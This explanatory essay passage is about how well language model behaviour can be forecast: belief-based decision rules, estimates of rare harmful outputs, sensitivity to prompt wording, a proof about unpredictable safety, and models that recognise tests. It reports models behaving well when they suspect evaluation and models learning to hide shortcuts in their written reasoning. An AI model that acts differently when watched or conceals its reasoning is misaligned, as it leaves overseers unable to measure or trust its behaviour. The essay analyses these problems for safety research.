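In some settings, a forecaster can predict a model's individual decisions after seeing a few of its other answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) examines whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, can account for its behaviour. Models made three kinds of judgement, with 500 cases of each: whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two experimental conditions would produce the higher result.

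For each case, the researchers asked for 16 different outputs. Some requests were for a probability, and others were for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds. The researchers inferred the belief *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For decisions with a stated threshold τ, their rule was

logit P(act) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, ln[x/(1 − x)]. Suppose that α is 0, that the model believes a patient is 50% likely to be ill, and that its instructions are to order a test if the probability is above one third. With β = 4, it orders the test 94% of the time. If the threshold is 60% instead, it orders the test 16% of the time. With β = 1, the figures are 67% and 40%, so the model's decisions depend much less on its belief.

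For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. The rule still worked well when fitted to two of the areas and tested on the third. Adding a second number to describe the belief brought no detectable improvement.

Less capable models were much harder to predict. Their answers were noisier and depended more on whether a question was framed as a threshold, a set of costs or a bet. So predictability, at least of this kind, increases with capability, even though more capable models are presumably more complicated internally.

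The result doesn't settle whether a language model really has beliefs, which is part of what Shanahan disputes. It is also narrower than a general theory of behaviour, because every question in the study concerned something with two possible states, and the forecaster had to see some of the model's answers about a case before predicting the others. Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred belief can change while a model reasons, so answers given before the reasoning may predict the final decision poorly.

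### Behaviour too rare to see in a test

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one request in a million. A developer who tests it on 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If users send 100 million requests a day, the model will give dangerous instructions about 100 times a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic get around this by estimating how likely each test request is to produce the bad reply, even when the model doesn't produce it. For a particular reply, this probability can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token, given the request and the tokens before it. Most requests have a negligible chance of producing the bad reply, and the risk comes mainly from the few with the highest chance.

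The researchers found that the highest probability of the bad reply across a sample of requests grows predictably with the number of requests. If *p* is that probability, then −ln(−ln *p*) rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the sample size. Each time the sample grows tenfold, the surprise of the bad reply to the worst request, −ln *p*, therefore shrinks by a roughly constant factor.

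In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests produces the bad reply once in a million attempts, a surprise of about 20 bits. The worst of 1,000 requests has a surprise of 16 bits, which is 0.8 times as much. If each further tenfold increase in the number of requests also multiplies the surprise by 0.8, the worst of a million requests will have a surprise of 16 × 0.8³, or about 8.2 bits, which is about one attempt in 300.

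Jones and colleagues successfully forecast several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had used to make the forecast. This partly meets the demand of Davis's pessimist, Doomimir, to identify a failure before it happens. But the developer has to know which behaviour to look for, and the test requests have to resemble the ones users will send. People trying to break a model's restrictions will deliberately send unusual ones.

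### Right on one try, wrong on the next

Small changes to a prompt can make a single reply hard to predict even when the model's average score is well known. Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). The accuracy of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights varied by as much as 76 percentage points.

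The most capable models are less affected by how a question is framed, but even a high average score doesn't guarantee consistent answers. In an invented example, a model might get 97% of a set of easy questions right on a single try, but only 87% when it has to be right on every one of several tries and rewordings of each question.

If the model always failed on the same questions, requiring consistency would not lower its score. The drop of 10 points means that on at least one question in ten, the result depends on the particular try or wording. So a user who sees such a model answer an easy question correctly can't be sure that it will do so next time.

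Someone running a chatbot may only need to know that its error rate will be 3%. For an agent that has to take 100 steps without a mistake, it also matters which steps the errors occur on. If the errors are independent, the agent will succeed about 5% of the time, but if they occur only on kinds of step that its task doesn't involve, it will always succeed.

### What a proof of unpredictability covers

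Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that some forecasts are impossible for mathematical reasons. They treat a model that receives a forbidden request as a learner. At each step, it guesses whether a candidate token belongs to the safest reply it could give, and they count its wrong guesses.

The Littlestone dimension of the set of safe replies is the smallest number of mistakes that any learner can guarantee not to exceed. It equals the largest number of yes-or-no questions that an opponent could ask in a row so that every possible pattern of answers still fits one of the replies. Earlier work proved that no method can always estimate this number to within a constant factor in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof relies on a widely held but unproved assumption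 about how hard certain logic puzzles are.

Spelda and Stritecky conclude that a model's safety can be unpredictable in this sense. They see this as partly good news, because attackers who can't see the safe replies find it just as hard to work out how to break the model's restrictions reliably.

The argument applies less to actual chatbots than its conclusion suggests. Ten questions have 1,024 patterns of answers, so a set of fewer than 1,024 replies must have a dimension below ten, and a set of a million replies has a dimension of at most 19. The theorem therefore still allows anyone to compute a rough upper limit on the dimension. The dimension describes how the best possible learner does on the worst possible sequence. A real model may be much worse than that learner, and the requests it receives may be much easier than that sequence, so a developer couldn't work out how often the model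 will fail even from the exact dimension.

A problem can be intractable in the worst case but manageable in practice. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a set of cities, yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. Problems are also often hard in practice without having been proved intractable. Nobody has proved that it's impossible to list every prompt that will get around a model's restrictions, but developers keep missing some.

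### Tests that models recognise

All forecasts from observed behaviour assume that a model will behave in use as it did during measurement. This assumption has become less reliable because models increasingly distinguish tests of their behaviour from ordinary work, often by noticing that a situation looks fake. The UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

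Some invented numbers show how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested could weaken a test. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, a developer can normally be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.1% of the time. But suppose the model suspects a test in 90% of the trials and always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 300 trials give any evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the developer can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than 1% of the time in those conditions.

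This assumption is pessimistic, since a model can mention that it may be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. But the developer can't find out how often that happens by running more tests of the same kind, because a larger sample doesn't correct for a difference between the test and real use.

### Objective, data and observation

Forecasts from the training objective have mostly predicted the direction of an effect. McCoy and colleagues used next-token prediction to work out which of two similar tasks would be harder for a model, and the incentive created by a penalty on written reasoning explains why models learn to hide their shortcuts. Neither forecast gives the size of the effect, but both can be made before the model is trained.

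Knowing the training data allows more specific predictions. For boilerplate that recurs thousands of times, counts from the corpus closely match a model's predictions, and how often a cipher appears in web text indicates whether GPT-4 could decode it. But experts who knew what was in the insecure-code examples failed to predict how training on them would affect the model.

Nearly all the successful numerical predictions come from observing models. The inputs to Hoffmann's formula are part of the training recipe, but its constants came from measuring 400 trained networks. The forecasts of GPT-4's loss, the decisions studied by Smolin and Wilder, and the rare behaviours studied by Anthropic also relied on measurements of models. Each forecast extended measurements from one range to another, and held as long as the training recipe, the kind of request and the model's representation of its situation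 stayed much the same.
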